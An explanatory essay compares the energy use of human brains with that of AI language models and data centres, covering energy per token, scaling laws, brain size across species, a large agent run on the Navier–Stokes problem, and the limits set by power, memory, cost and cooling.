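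### How much energy does a language model use per word?

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because engineers can measure the energy they use per token (a word or part of one). In a simple estimate from a lecture at the University of Illinois (2026), a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) uses about 10 joules per word. Each word takes about a trillion multiplications, and the best chips do about 100 billion multiplications per joule.

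Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, argue that public estimates often overlook how efficiently large services run. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, reports their medians for models with more than 200 billion parameters. A standard answer of 300 tokens takes 0.31 watt-hours, and a long piece of reasoning with 5,000 tokens takes 3.91:

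0.31 Wh × 3,600 J/Wh ÷ 300 = 3.7 J per token

3.91 Wh × 3,600 J/Wh ÷ 5,000 = 2.8 J per token

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* independently estimates that a typical question to GPT-4o uses about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of an older, widely repeated figure.

The brain's energy use per token depends on how fast a person produces words. Someone who writes one token per second uses 20 joules per token, and someone who talks at 150 words a minute uses about 6. Cannell suggests that the brain may be able to think at about 10 tokens per second, which would take 2 joules per token. Dividing 3.7 joules per token by these figures gives an f of about 0.2 for writing, 0.6 for talking and 1.9 for thought at Cannell's speed.

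These values are so low because one machine serves many people at once. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it can use the same fetch to produce a token for each of many users. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares serving many users at once to running a bus, and serving one user quickly to driving a racing car. The bus is slower but costs much less per passenger. Cannell's figure of 300 kilowatts is the power used when the machine serves only one person.

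Newer chips have lowered the energy further. Patel and colleagues found that GB300 systems could produce up to 100 times as many tokens as a well-tuned system of older H100 chips, partly by using less precise numbers. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model, on GB300 chips at $0.05 per million tokens when each user receives 95 tokens a second. From this and the hourly price of a chip, one can estimate the energy:

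$2.31 ÷ $0.05 = about 46 million tokens per hour, or 12,800 per second

2,000 W ÷ 12,800 = about 0.16 J per token

The true figure for written text may be higher, because the model in this test reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. If the $0.05 covers both, each written token takes about 1.4 joules. Raising the speed to 240 tokens a second per user also raises the price to $0.67 per million tokens, about 13 times as much.

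### Why the estimates differ so much

The published estimates of f differ by more than a factor of a trillion, mainly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate compares | f |
|---|---|
| Simulating neurons in detail (Stiefel and Coggan, as published) | 27 trillion |
| The same, with the division corrected | 6.5 trillion |
| A computer with a mind's storage and processing (Krauss) | 1 trillion |
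| An H100 chip, if a brain does 10^18 operations per second | 35,000 |
| One copy of a brain-sized network (*Brain Efficiency*) | 15,000 |
| An H100 chip, if a brain does 10^15 operations per second | 35 |
| Text from large models (Oviedo and colleagues) | 0.1 to 2 |
| Text from DeepSeek R1 on 2026 chips | 0.01 to 0.7 |

The figure of 35 comes from *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, which estimates that a brain and an H100 both perform about 10^15 operations per second, the brain on 20 watts and the H100 on 700. Replacing the estimate for the brain with AI Impacts' median of 10^18 raises f a thousandfold. Sandberg says this method "will give you any answer you want". The clock speeds essay also points out that a brain with 10^15 operations per second could in principle run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Brains don't produce text that quickly, so they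 must spend most of their operations on something else or use them very differently.

The choice of what energy to count also matters, though much less. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) puts the processors at 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, so measuring the chips alone leaves out up to half. A brain can't work without a body, and counting the whole body's energy would make f about five times smaller. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, argue that such comparisons are meaningful only when researchers state what energy they count and hold the task fixed.

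The task is the weakest part of the low estimates. A token from a model and a word from a person may represent very different amounts of thought, and a model that needs 50 times as many tokens to solve a problem has an f 50 times as high. Comparing finished work is fairer. Willison (2026) reports an estimate by Simon P. Couch, a heavy user of coding agents, which are AI programs that write and test software over many steps. Couch's daily use came to about 4,400 typical questions:

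4,400 × 0.3 Wh = about 1.3 kWh

A brain uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour working day. If the agents did one programmer's work for the day, f would be about 8, and if they did the work of ten, it would be below 1. Nobody measured the agents' work, but f would reach even 10 million only if they did less than a millionth of a programmer's daily work.

Krauss's estimate implied that the world's electricity supply could not run one machine with the abilities of a human mind. AI systems now write complex software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, in data centres that use a small fraction of that supply. For work of this kind, f must be far below a trillion. AI systems now work in areas that include much of what people do at a desk, and they do so without reproducing the brain's computations, though Stiefel and Coggan could reply that these areas are still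 limited.

The objection is stronger for machines that must carry their own power. A robot with f = 1,000 would need 20 kilowatts for computation alone, enough to drain a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery in three hours. It could send the harder computations to a data centre by radio, but not the split-second ones that keep it from falling over.

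## Does more power buy more intelligence?

The argument from power assumes that more computation yields more intelligence. A larger brain that uses more energy doesn't reliably make an animal more intelligent. Language models have improved with computation over a very wide range, but each further improvement takes several times as much computation as the one before.

### Brain size across species

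Relative brain size puts humans first among animals, but its ranking of other species is less believable. The African elephant's brain is only 1.3 times the size expected for its body, about the same ratio as a squirrel's (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014, *The elephant brain in numbers*). Capuchin monkeys have higher values than great apes, although the apes behave more flexibly. According to *Why big brains?*, a species' relative brain size may also rise just because its body has recently shrunk.

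*Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes a comparison of non-human primates in which overall brain size predicted cognitive ability better than brain size relative to body size did. But in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, which covered only a few species, neither measure predicted how well a species did on a test of social understanding.

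Outside the primates, absolute size fails too, because it would rank elephants and many whales above people.

| | Human | African elephant | Minke whale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass (kg) | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| All neurons (billions) | 86 | 257 | 57 |
| Neurons in the cortex (billions) | 16 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

Karbowski's exponent of 0.86 implies that an elephant's brain would use about 50 watts, two and a half times as much as ours. Elephants have excellent long-term memories, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* rates them below chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in mirrors.

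Only the number of neurons in the cortex puts humans first in this table. That supports Herculano-Houzel's view that cortical neurons matter most, but she revised her hypothesis because of the elephant. She had earlier proposed counting the neurons of the cortex and cerebellum together, and by that count an elephant should be far more intelligent than a person. There is a reasonable case for leaving the cerebellum out, since *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* suggests that elephants need a large one partly to control the trunk, which has about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle. Still, the table is a weaker test of the cortical count than it would be if researchers had settled on that measure before seeing the elephant, the hardest case.

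Whales could also have been a counterexample to the new version. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* estimated that long-finned pilot whales have 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, almost twice as many as humans. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) argues that such estimates are far too high. An earlier team had estimated 12.8 billion neurons in the minke whale's cortex after examining 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counting at most 215 neurons per brain. Avelino-de-Souza's team applied Herculano-Houzel's nucleus-counting method to half a brain, doubled the result and got 3.2 billion.

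The criticism of the earlier sampling is convincing, but the new count comes from one animal. Herculano-Houzel also co-wrote the new study, and its result protects the hypothesis. For the pilot whale, the team has only a prediction of about 3 billion cortical neurons, based on related hoofed mammals. If a direct count confirmed the older figure, humans would no longer have the most cortical neurons.

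Whale brains may have grown for reasons other than intelligence. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues mention a proposal that whale brains grew as the oceans cooled, to keep neurons working in water that draws heat from the body much faster than air does. Any ranking of species by intelligence is also rough, because animals are good at different things. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* rejects the idea that some mammals are uniformly more intelligent than others.

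The best biological support for the idea that more power brings more intelligence comes from comparing humans with other primates. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains and stands out only in its number of neurons. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas, so a modest increase in neurons, with the same general brain design, may have had very large effects. But people also have language and learn from thousands of years of other people's discoveries, and nobody knows how much of the gap in intelligence comes from neurons alone.

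### Brain volume and test scores

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. The first MRI study of this link found a correlation of 0.51, but later results were mostly much lower. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and got 0.24. When they chose and analysed the studies in many other reasonable ways, they got values from 0.10 to 0.37. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 in 18,426 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

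Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for statistically:

0.24² = 0.058, or about 6%

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so someone whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average would score, on average,

0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points higher

The correlation between brain size and test scores doesn't show that larger brains cause higher scores, since good childhood nutrition, for example, could raise both. Men also have larger brains than women on average, but their mean intelligence differs little or not at all, so other features of a brain can evidently make up for smaller size.

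A weak correlation between brain size and intelligence within one species is very little evidence about the effect of a tenfold change in size. Adult human brain volumes have a standard deviation of only about 10% of the average, so other differences between people easily hide the effect of size. Among cars whose engines differ in size by 10%, weight and shape might explain most of the variation in top speed, but a car with an engine a tenth the size would still be much slower.

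The correlation between brain volume and IQ can't be extrapolated to much larger brains. A brain ten times larger would gain 324 points if every extra 10% of today's average volume added 3.6 points. It would gain only about 87 if the 3.6 points came from each successive 10% increase, compounded, because about 24 such increases make a tenfold change. We can't tell from human data which rule is right, and no IQ test measures scores that high.

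### How a language model's error falls with computation

Engineers can change the size of a machine and measure the result directly, which biologists can't easily do with brains. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its error, or loss, is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

averaged over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 5% would have a loss of about 3, and a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.

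Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When they divided the computation well between a larger model and longer training, loss followed a scaling law:

loss = a × computation^−0.05

With ten times the computation, the loss is multiplied by

10^−0.05 = 0.89

which is a fall of about 11%.

| Computation | Fall in loss |
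|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% |
| 100 times | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 29% |
| 1 million times | 50% |

Their models were tiny by current standards, and the exponent depends on the data and training method, but the general pattern has lasted. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again finds that the loss of standard language models follows an approximate power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the slope can differ from one range to another, so the law summarises measurements and isn't a universal theorem.

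The loss can't fall to zero, because no reader can always guess the next word. A more realistic formula includes a floor:

loss = floor + a × computation^−b

Suppose the loss is 3, the floor is 1.5 and b is 0.05. Using ten times as much computation then reduces the part of the loss above the floor by 11%, so the total loss falls by only about 5%.

### Small falls in error, large gains in ability

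An average over all tokens can hide a large change in a few important ones. Suppose that 10 tokens in a 1,000-token text are the answers to sums, and that a better model raises the probability of each correct answer from 10% to 90%. If the average loss was 3 and nothing else changes, the total loss falls by

10 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 22

22 ÷ (1,000 × 3) = 0.7%

In this hypothetical example, the model goes from usually failing at arithmetic to usually succeeding, but its loss falls by less than 1%. Conversely, an 11% fall in loss could come entirely from better guesses about spelling and style, so we can't tell from the loss alone what a model has learned to do.

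Small improvements also add up over long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task in which every step must be right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the longest task that a model can finish half the time has

steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

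Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a short test, yet it makes the possible tasks ten times longer.

Under this formula, a small fall in error doesn't by itself produce a large gain in ability. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts mistakes by 90%. If mistakes fell by only 11%, from 1% of steps to 0.89%, the limit would rise from 69 steps to about 78. Tasks can become much longer only if the mistakes that matter become rarer much faster than the average loss falls.

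This seems to happen in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning, so the larger models were simply more reliable. The models covered only a small range of sizes, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and even the best of them fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

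### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model can also use more power to reason longer before each answer. In a 2025 test, the language model DeepSeek-V3 could not add even four numbers from a list in one turn when it had to answer immediately. R1, a version trained to reason in writing first, added more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 added over 2,100 with reasoning. Models without reasoning, including larger ones, made more mistakes once their earlier answers contained mistakes, but reasoning models did not.

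Giving AI agents more time eventually brings smaller gains. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested agents on real research problems and found that they made most of their progress early and typically levelled off after about nine hours. After that, they spent much of their budget debugging and repeating similar experiments.

Retrying has a similar limit. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), agents that work with images solved 62% of tasks at the first attempt, 70% within two and 75% within three. If each attempt had been an independent chance of 62%, the share solved within three attempts would have been

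1 − 0.38³ = 95%

The agents fell far short of this, reaching only 79% after five attempts, because some tasks were harder than others and new plans mostly repeated old ones.

Both studies date from early 2026 and describe particular agents, so nine hours is not a general limit. By September, OpenAI's agents were still making progress on a mathematical problem after more than three days.

### Larger, faster or more copies

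An operator with ten times the power can spend it on a larger model, a faster one or more copies of the same one.

A larger model makes better predictions. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law for model size, a model with ten times as many parameters has 10^−0.076, or 0.84, times the loss, provided that there is enough training data. It also needs roughly ten times as many operations per token. An operator can't make an existing model larger just by plugging in more chips, because someone has to train the larger model.

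A faster model gives the same answers sooner, so it can do more reasoning before a deadline. Speed is expensive, though. SemiAnalysis' price per token rose 13-fold for a faster DeepSeek R1.

More copies are the easiest to add, and what they achieve depends on the problem. If each copy has a probability q of solving a problem and the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n copies solves it is

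1 − (1 − q)^n

For a one-in-10,000 chance and 10,000 copies, this gives

1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 63%

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance is usually lower. If q is 0, a million copies are no better than one. Sinha and colleagues also found that combining many answers from a smaller model didn't match the gain from using a larger one.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

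The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the proof has passed a check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

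Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures for the run. The agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. At 2.8 joules per token, the median from Oviedo and colleagues for long reasoning, the energy was

130 billion × 2.8 J = 3.6 × 10^11 J, or about 100 MWh

100 MWh ÷ 88 h = about 1.1 MW

100,000,000 Wh ÷ 20 W = 5 million hours, or about 570 years

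The agents used roughly as much energy as one human brain does in 570 years. The brains of ten mathematicians working on the problem throughout those 90 years would have used more. The model may need several times as much energy per token as this estimate assumes, and the total leaves out training, reading, the final check and the human mathematics that the model learned from. But even ten times the estimated power would be 11 megawatts, about 1% of what a gigawatt site uses.

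The result is strong evidence that machines can do some of the hardest intellectual work on a realistic amount of power. It is weaker evidence that running many copies helps, because the model was also new. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its strongest public model at the time. To separate the effect of the copies from that of the new model, someone would have to give the same problem to 10,000 copies of an older model and to a single copy of the new one.

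Information may have helped too. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that two of the Clay Institute's prize problems had been solved, and such rumours make it more worthwhile to spend millions of dollars on a problem. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems with help from AI models and had made a breakthrough in August. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see this work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The pair's breakthrough suggests that a few people working closely with AI can reach results of this kind without 10,000 agents.

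### Which problems divide well?

Proving a theorem suits a large group of agents because they can try many approaches at once and only one has to succeed. Software such as Lean can check whether a proof is correct. Searching a program for security holes also suits a large group, since an agent can test whether an attack works.

Dividing the work helps less when nobody can tell which answer is best. Ten thousand agents could each write a plan for ending a war, but picking a good plan might be as hard as writing one. If the agents vote, they may all prefer the same bad plan.

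Amdahl's law also limits the speedup from running more copies, because some steps have to happen in order. A drug trial that must follow patients for five years takes five years however many agents work on it. For problems like this, a better model that chooses the right experiment at the start may help more than any number of copies.

Many problems lie in between. The Navier–Stokes agents sent about 270 messages each, so they were probably building on one another's partial results. Such exchanges help only if the agents can recognise each other's good ideas. OpenAI's wider effort covered all the open prize problems, but OpenAI announced a solution to only one. The effort used about 300 billion tokens, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes.

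### Is there a ceiling?

The scaling law is the simplest reason to expect steep diminishing returns. A company that has multiplied its computation by 1,000 must multiply it by another ten to reduce the loss by the next 11%. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must level off before the loss reaches zero. The plateaus in research agents and repeated attempts suggest that adding computation when a model is used has limits too.

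Some tasks also limit how much extra intelligence can help. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a more intelligent player could do no better. Weather forecasters can't predict a particular storm months ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow too quickly.

But a model close to the lowest possible loss could still be gaining important skills, because the last predictable part of a text may include its hardest reasoning, such as the next line of a difficult proof. The limits on particular tasks also don't have to lie near human performance. Chess programs play far better than the best human players, and the biological limits on brain size have nothing to do with how hard mathematics is.

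Diminishing returns are therefore a better objection to unlimited growth than to machines that exceed people. Building a machine somewhat better than the best human at many kinds of work doesn't require performance to keep improving with power forever. The objection is much stronger against the claim that a thousand times the power would make a machine a thousand times as intelligent, which neither the loss figures nor the agent experiments support.

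### Power, better methods and data

AI systems have improved for several reasons at once, and only some of the progress comes from using more electricity. A rough way to separate them is

effective computation = power × time × operations per joule × gain from better methods

The last factor is how many times more computation an older method would need for the same result. Suppose that over some period developers use ten times the power, chips do ten times as many operations per joule, better methods contribute another factor of ten, and training time stays the same. Effective computation then rises 1,000-fold, and the loss falls by 29% under the 2020 scaling law. The extra power alone would have reduced it by 11%. Crediting the whole improvement to electricity would therefore lead to a large overestimate of the gain from adding more power.

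Better methods and more power also depend on each other. R1 could add far more numbers than DeepSeek-V3 because its developers had trained it to reason in writing, but each answer then took many more tokens, and so more energy. Without that training, the same energy could have run more copies of V3, but each copy would still have struggled to add four numbers.

A shortage of data can limit a model even when power is plentiful. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a performance penalty, and that returns diminish if only one of the two grows. Later researchers have revised the best balance between them, but a developer with more electricity and no new data still gets less from each extra watt. A model's own solutions to practice problems can partly replace written text as training data, if a program checks them and the model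 learns from those that pass. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers.

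## What limits the power that machines can use?

Even where more computation would help, someone has to generate the electricity, bring it to the site, make the chips that use it and remove the heat. In late 2026, each of these steps is slow, expensive or short of supply. For data centres, these constraints limit how fast power use can grow more than how large it can eventually become. Robots and phones face a tighter limit because they carry their energy with them.

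### Human brains and data centres on one scale

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power the computing hardware at each large site can draw. Dividing each estimate by 20 watts gives the number of human brains that would use the same power.

| Site | Power for computing (MW) | Human brains on the same power |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 | 52 million |
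| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 47 million |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 | 41 million |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft), planned for 2028 | 2,263 | 113 million |

These figures are capacities, which sites don't always reach. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The figures also leave out cooling and other overheads, which add about a fifth at companies such as Amazon and about two fifths at many others. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts of electricity on average, and the brains of its 1.4 million residents use about 28 megawatts.

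The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks energy use for its member governments. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all data centres in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours):

485 TWh ÷ 8,760 h = about 55 GW

8 billion brains × 20 W = 160 GW

All the world's data centres therefore used about a third as much power as all human brains. Most of that power went to ordinary computing such as websites and storage. The IEA expects AI-focused sites to triple their consumption to about 465 terawatt-hours by 2030, which implies roughly 150 terawatt-hours in 2025. The 2025 figure is an average of 17 gigawatts, or about a tenth of the power of all human brains.

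The IEA raised its forecast in November 2026. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, gives the new figure for all data centres in 2030 as about 1,000 terawatt-hours, or 114 gigawatts. If consumption kept growing at that pace, data centres would start using more power than all human brains in about 2032 or 2033. But if machines needed 1,000 times as much power as brains to do the same work, the 160 gigawatts that human brains use would let machines do the work of only 8 million people.

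Data centres used 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, whereas the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. The 1.7% is based on world consumption of 28,600 terawatt-hours, the figure given in Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*. A fifth of the world's electricity would be about 650 gigawatts, 12 times what data centres use now.

Electricity is also only part of the energy people use. The IEA equates 13 exajoules with 3% of the world's final energy consumption, which implies a total of about 430 exajoules. The 485 terawatt-hours come to 1.7 exajoules, or 0.4% of that total. The world could clearly supply much more, but a data centre needs its power soon and at a particular place.

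### Getting power to the site

A large site needs a high-voltage connection, and the grid operator must first check whether existing lines and power stations can carry the load. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the IEA, found that this process can take five to ten years in many places. Transformers alone take two to three years to arrive.

The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stalled in grid connection queues worldwide, including solar farms, wind farms and data centres. It estimates that better use of existing grids could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them. In Texas, large users had requested more than 230 gigawatts by January 2026, although the state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, so the queue is a poor guide to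 future demand, but the grid operator still has to study the applications.

Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) describes one of the largest requests, for up to 6 gigawatts at a campus in Arizona. Six gigawatts would power 300 million human brains. SpaceX cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades, and gas turbines may supply the site in the meantime.

AI sites are also hard to supply because their demand for power can change abruptly. During training, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange data, so demand can swing by tens of megawatts, around half of a site's rated capacity, in less than a second. (A brain uses about twenty watts, and hard thinking changes that by about one watt.) Without batteries or other storage to smooth them, the swings at AI sites can damage equipment and disturb the local grid.

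Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity, usually from gas. Generators break down and need servicing, so Spencer and Singh estimate that a site must install 30 to 70% more capacity than it uses. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, describes a deal in which Anthropic took over another firm's orders for 1.7 gigawatts of generators. With that margin, they could reliably supply

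1.7 GW ÷ 1.7 = 1.0 GW, to 1.7 GW ÷ 1.3 = 1.3 GW

or about one site the size of New Carlisle. Buying someone else's orders makes sense when a new gas turbine can take around five years to arrive. Technology companies have also announced 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors for data centres, but the first won't run until about 2030.

### Memory and packaging

A site with enough electricity still needs chips. An AI processor has to fetch a model's parameters very quickly, so manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside it. In 2025, too few factories could join these parts, a process called advanced packaging. By early 2026, memory had become the tighter constraint.

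High-bandwidth memory takes three times as much silicon wafer as ordinary memory of the same capacity. Leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Between late 2024 and early 2026, memory prices rose about tenfold and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes around two years to start up, so Spencer and Singh expect the shortage to last until at least late 2027.

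In the meantime, memory makers can supply enough memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year. That is less than companies want to buy, but it would still add as much power each year as 1.25 billion human brains use.

Sources disagree on which constraint matters most. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, identifies power grids as the bottleneck, rather than AI chips. The article also reports 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Equipping them would take two years of memory production at the maximum rate. Power and memory therefore both seem to be limiting, and relieving one constraint would soon expose the other.

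### The cost of a gigawatt

A cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its chips, which is five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a similar figure for a real site:

$31.2 billion ÷ 824,000 kW = about $38,000 per kW

At $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, equipment that draws 20 watts, as much as a human brain, costs $800 to $1,000. Equipment that draws as much power as all human brains combined would cost $6.4 to $8 trillion.

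Five years of electricity at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour would add only about a tenth to this cost. Anthropic's generators cost $2,000 per kilowatt. An operator can therefore afford to pay well above the usual price to get electricity a year sooner, since the alternative is to leave far more expensive chips idle.

The larger financial constraint is that the companies are running out of their own money. Spencer and Singh estimate that data centres will need $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. The largest cloud companies and their newer rivals planned to spend $715 billion in 2026, which would use almost all the cash from their operations. AI companies borrowed around $200 billion in 2025. If lenders came to doubt that AI would earn enough to repay them, construction would slow even if there were plenty of electricity.

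### People who don't want a data centre nearby

Neighbours and governments can also refuse to allow new data centres. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. In a Pew survey that summer, 54% called data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

Opposition blocked or delayed 20 US data-centre projects worth an estimated $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Arizona's attorney general has asked Cochise County to postpone its vote on the SpaceX campus. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and later invited applications for just 200 megawatts.

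Local refusals mostly delay data centre projects or move them to places more willing to accept them. Remote sites are uncommon, however. Of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. A national limit would be much harder to avoid than a local refusal, and unlike a shortage of transformers, it wouldn't end when factories caught up with demand.

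### How heat leaves a data centre

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip becomes heat. One of Nvidia's current processors uses about 1,000 watts, as much as 50 brains. The heat passes through the silicon into a metal plate pressed against the chip. In an air-cooled server, the plate has fins and a fan blows air across them. In a liquid-cooled server, coolant flows through channels in the plate, much as blood carries heat out of the brain. The coolant then passes the heat to a separate water circuit, which carries the heat outside to large fans or cooling towers.

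The most important unit is the rack, a cabinet of servers about the size of a large refrigerator. The table shows the flow of air or water needed to keep it from warming by more than 10 °C, assuming air enters through a front of 1.2 square metres.

| Nvidia rack | Heat (kW) | Air (m³ per second) | Air speed (km/h) | Water (litres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | 1.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Current | 130 | 11 | 33 | 3 |
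| Announced | 600 | 50 | 150 | 14 |

Air moving at walking pace could cool the 2020 rack, but the announced rack would need air moving at hurricane speed. A few ordinary water pipes could cool it instead, because a litre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature. If a rack takes up about two cubic metres, the 2020 model produced 7 watts of heat per litre, half as much as a brain. The current model produces 65 watts per litre, and the announced one would produce 300.

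Engineers accept this extra heat because the chips in a rack work as a single computer. Packing them closely shortens the connections, which saves time and electricity. Dense racks also need more current, so manufacturers plan to raise the supply from 400 volts to 800 or more. Doubling the voltage lets a cable with a quarter of the cross-sectional area carry the same power.

Cooling adds to the electricity bill. The best large sites use 10 to 20% more power than their computing hardware does, and older ones 50 to 70% more. Removing all the heat from a 1-gigawatt site by evaporating water would take about 36 million litres a day. Fans that blow outside air over sealed pipes avoid this water use but need more electricity, particularly in hot weather. Cooling affects where a company builds and what it pays, but it doesn't set a maximum size for a site, because the operator can add more pipes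 and fans.

### One training run at several sites

A company that can't get a gigawatt in one place could try using five sites of 200 megawatts. This works well for answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copies of the model. Spencer and Singh report that AI now uses more energy for running models than for training them, which means much of the demand can already be spread across sites.

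Training a single model is harder to divide. In the simplest method, each site has a copy of the model and learns from different text. After every step, the sites combine their corrections so that the copies stay identical. For a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes per correction, each site has to send about

1 trillion × 2 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 16 terabits

Over a link that carries one terabit per second, this takes 16 seconds. If the chips need 10 seconds to compute a step, they would be idle for longer than they compute. Ten such links would cut the transfer to 1.6 seconds, and engineers can reduce the idle time further by sending the first corrections while the chips compute the rest. The sites could also combine their corrections only once every hundred steps, but the copies would then drift apart between exchanges, and some of the computation might be wasted.

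Distance matters less, because a signal crosses 1,500 kilometres of glass fibre in about 7.5 milliseconds, a tiny fraction of a 10-second step. But chips that share the work of a single copy of the model exchange data many times within each step, so they have to stay close together. Splitting a run requires extra fibre and loses some efficiency, but this may be better than waiting years for one large power connection. A single large site is still simpler, and Epoch AI notes that such sites make it easier to train more capable models.

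### Years instead of generations

An animal's body and way of life determine its energy supply, which changes only over many generations. The human brain has grown by a little more than half in about 1.6 million years, while the power of the New Carlisle data center should grow by 86%, to 1,925 megawatts, by 2028.

The recent pace has been even faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a 3.3-fold increase each year. Leading AI chips do roughly 35% more computation per watt each year, so power must account for most of the growth:

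3.3 ÷ 1.35 = about 2.4 times as much power each year

The largest site's power can't keep growing 2.4-fold a year for long. After five years at that rate, a 1-gigawatt site would become an 80-gigawatt one, using more power than all the world's data centres did in 2025. Planned growth already looks slower. At 2.4-fold a year, the largest site would reach nearly 4 gigawatts by the middle of 2028, but Epoch AI expects the largest to be 2.3 gigawatts by then. Epoch AI lists only projects that have started construction, so one that starts later could still narrow the gap.

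Like a young animal, a data centre uses resources long before it earns any. Investors pay for it during this period, much as parents feed their young. They can commit far more in a year than any parent could, but they can also withdraw funding much faster than evolution can reduce the size of a brain.

### Robots, cars and phones

Machines that carry their own energy have a budget more like an animal's, but a lithium-ion battery stores only about 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, compared with about 9 for body fat. A kilogram of fat would power a 20-watt brain for almost 19 days, while a kilogram of battery would power it for 12.5 hours.

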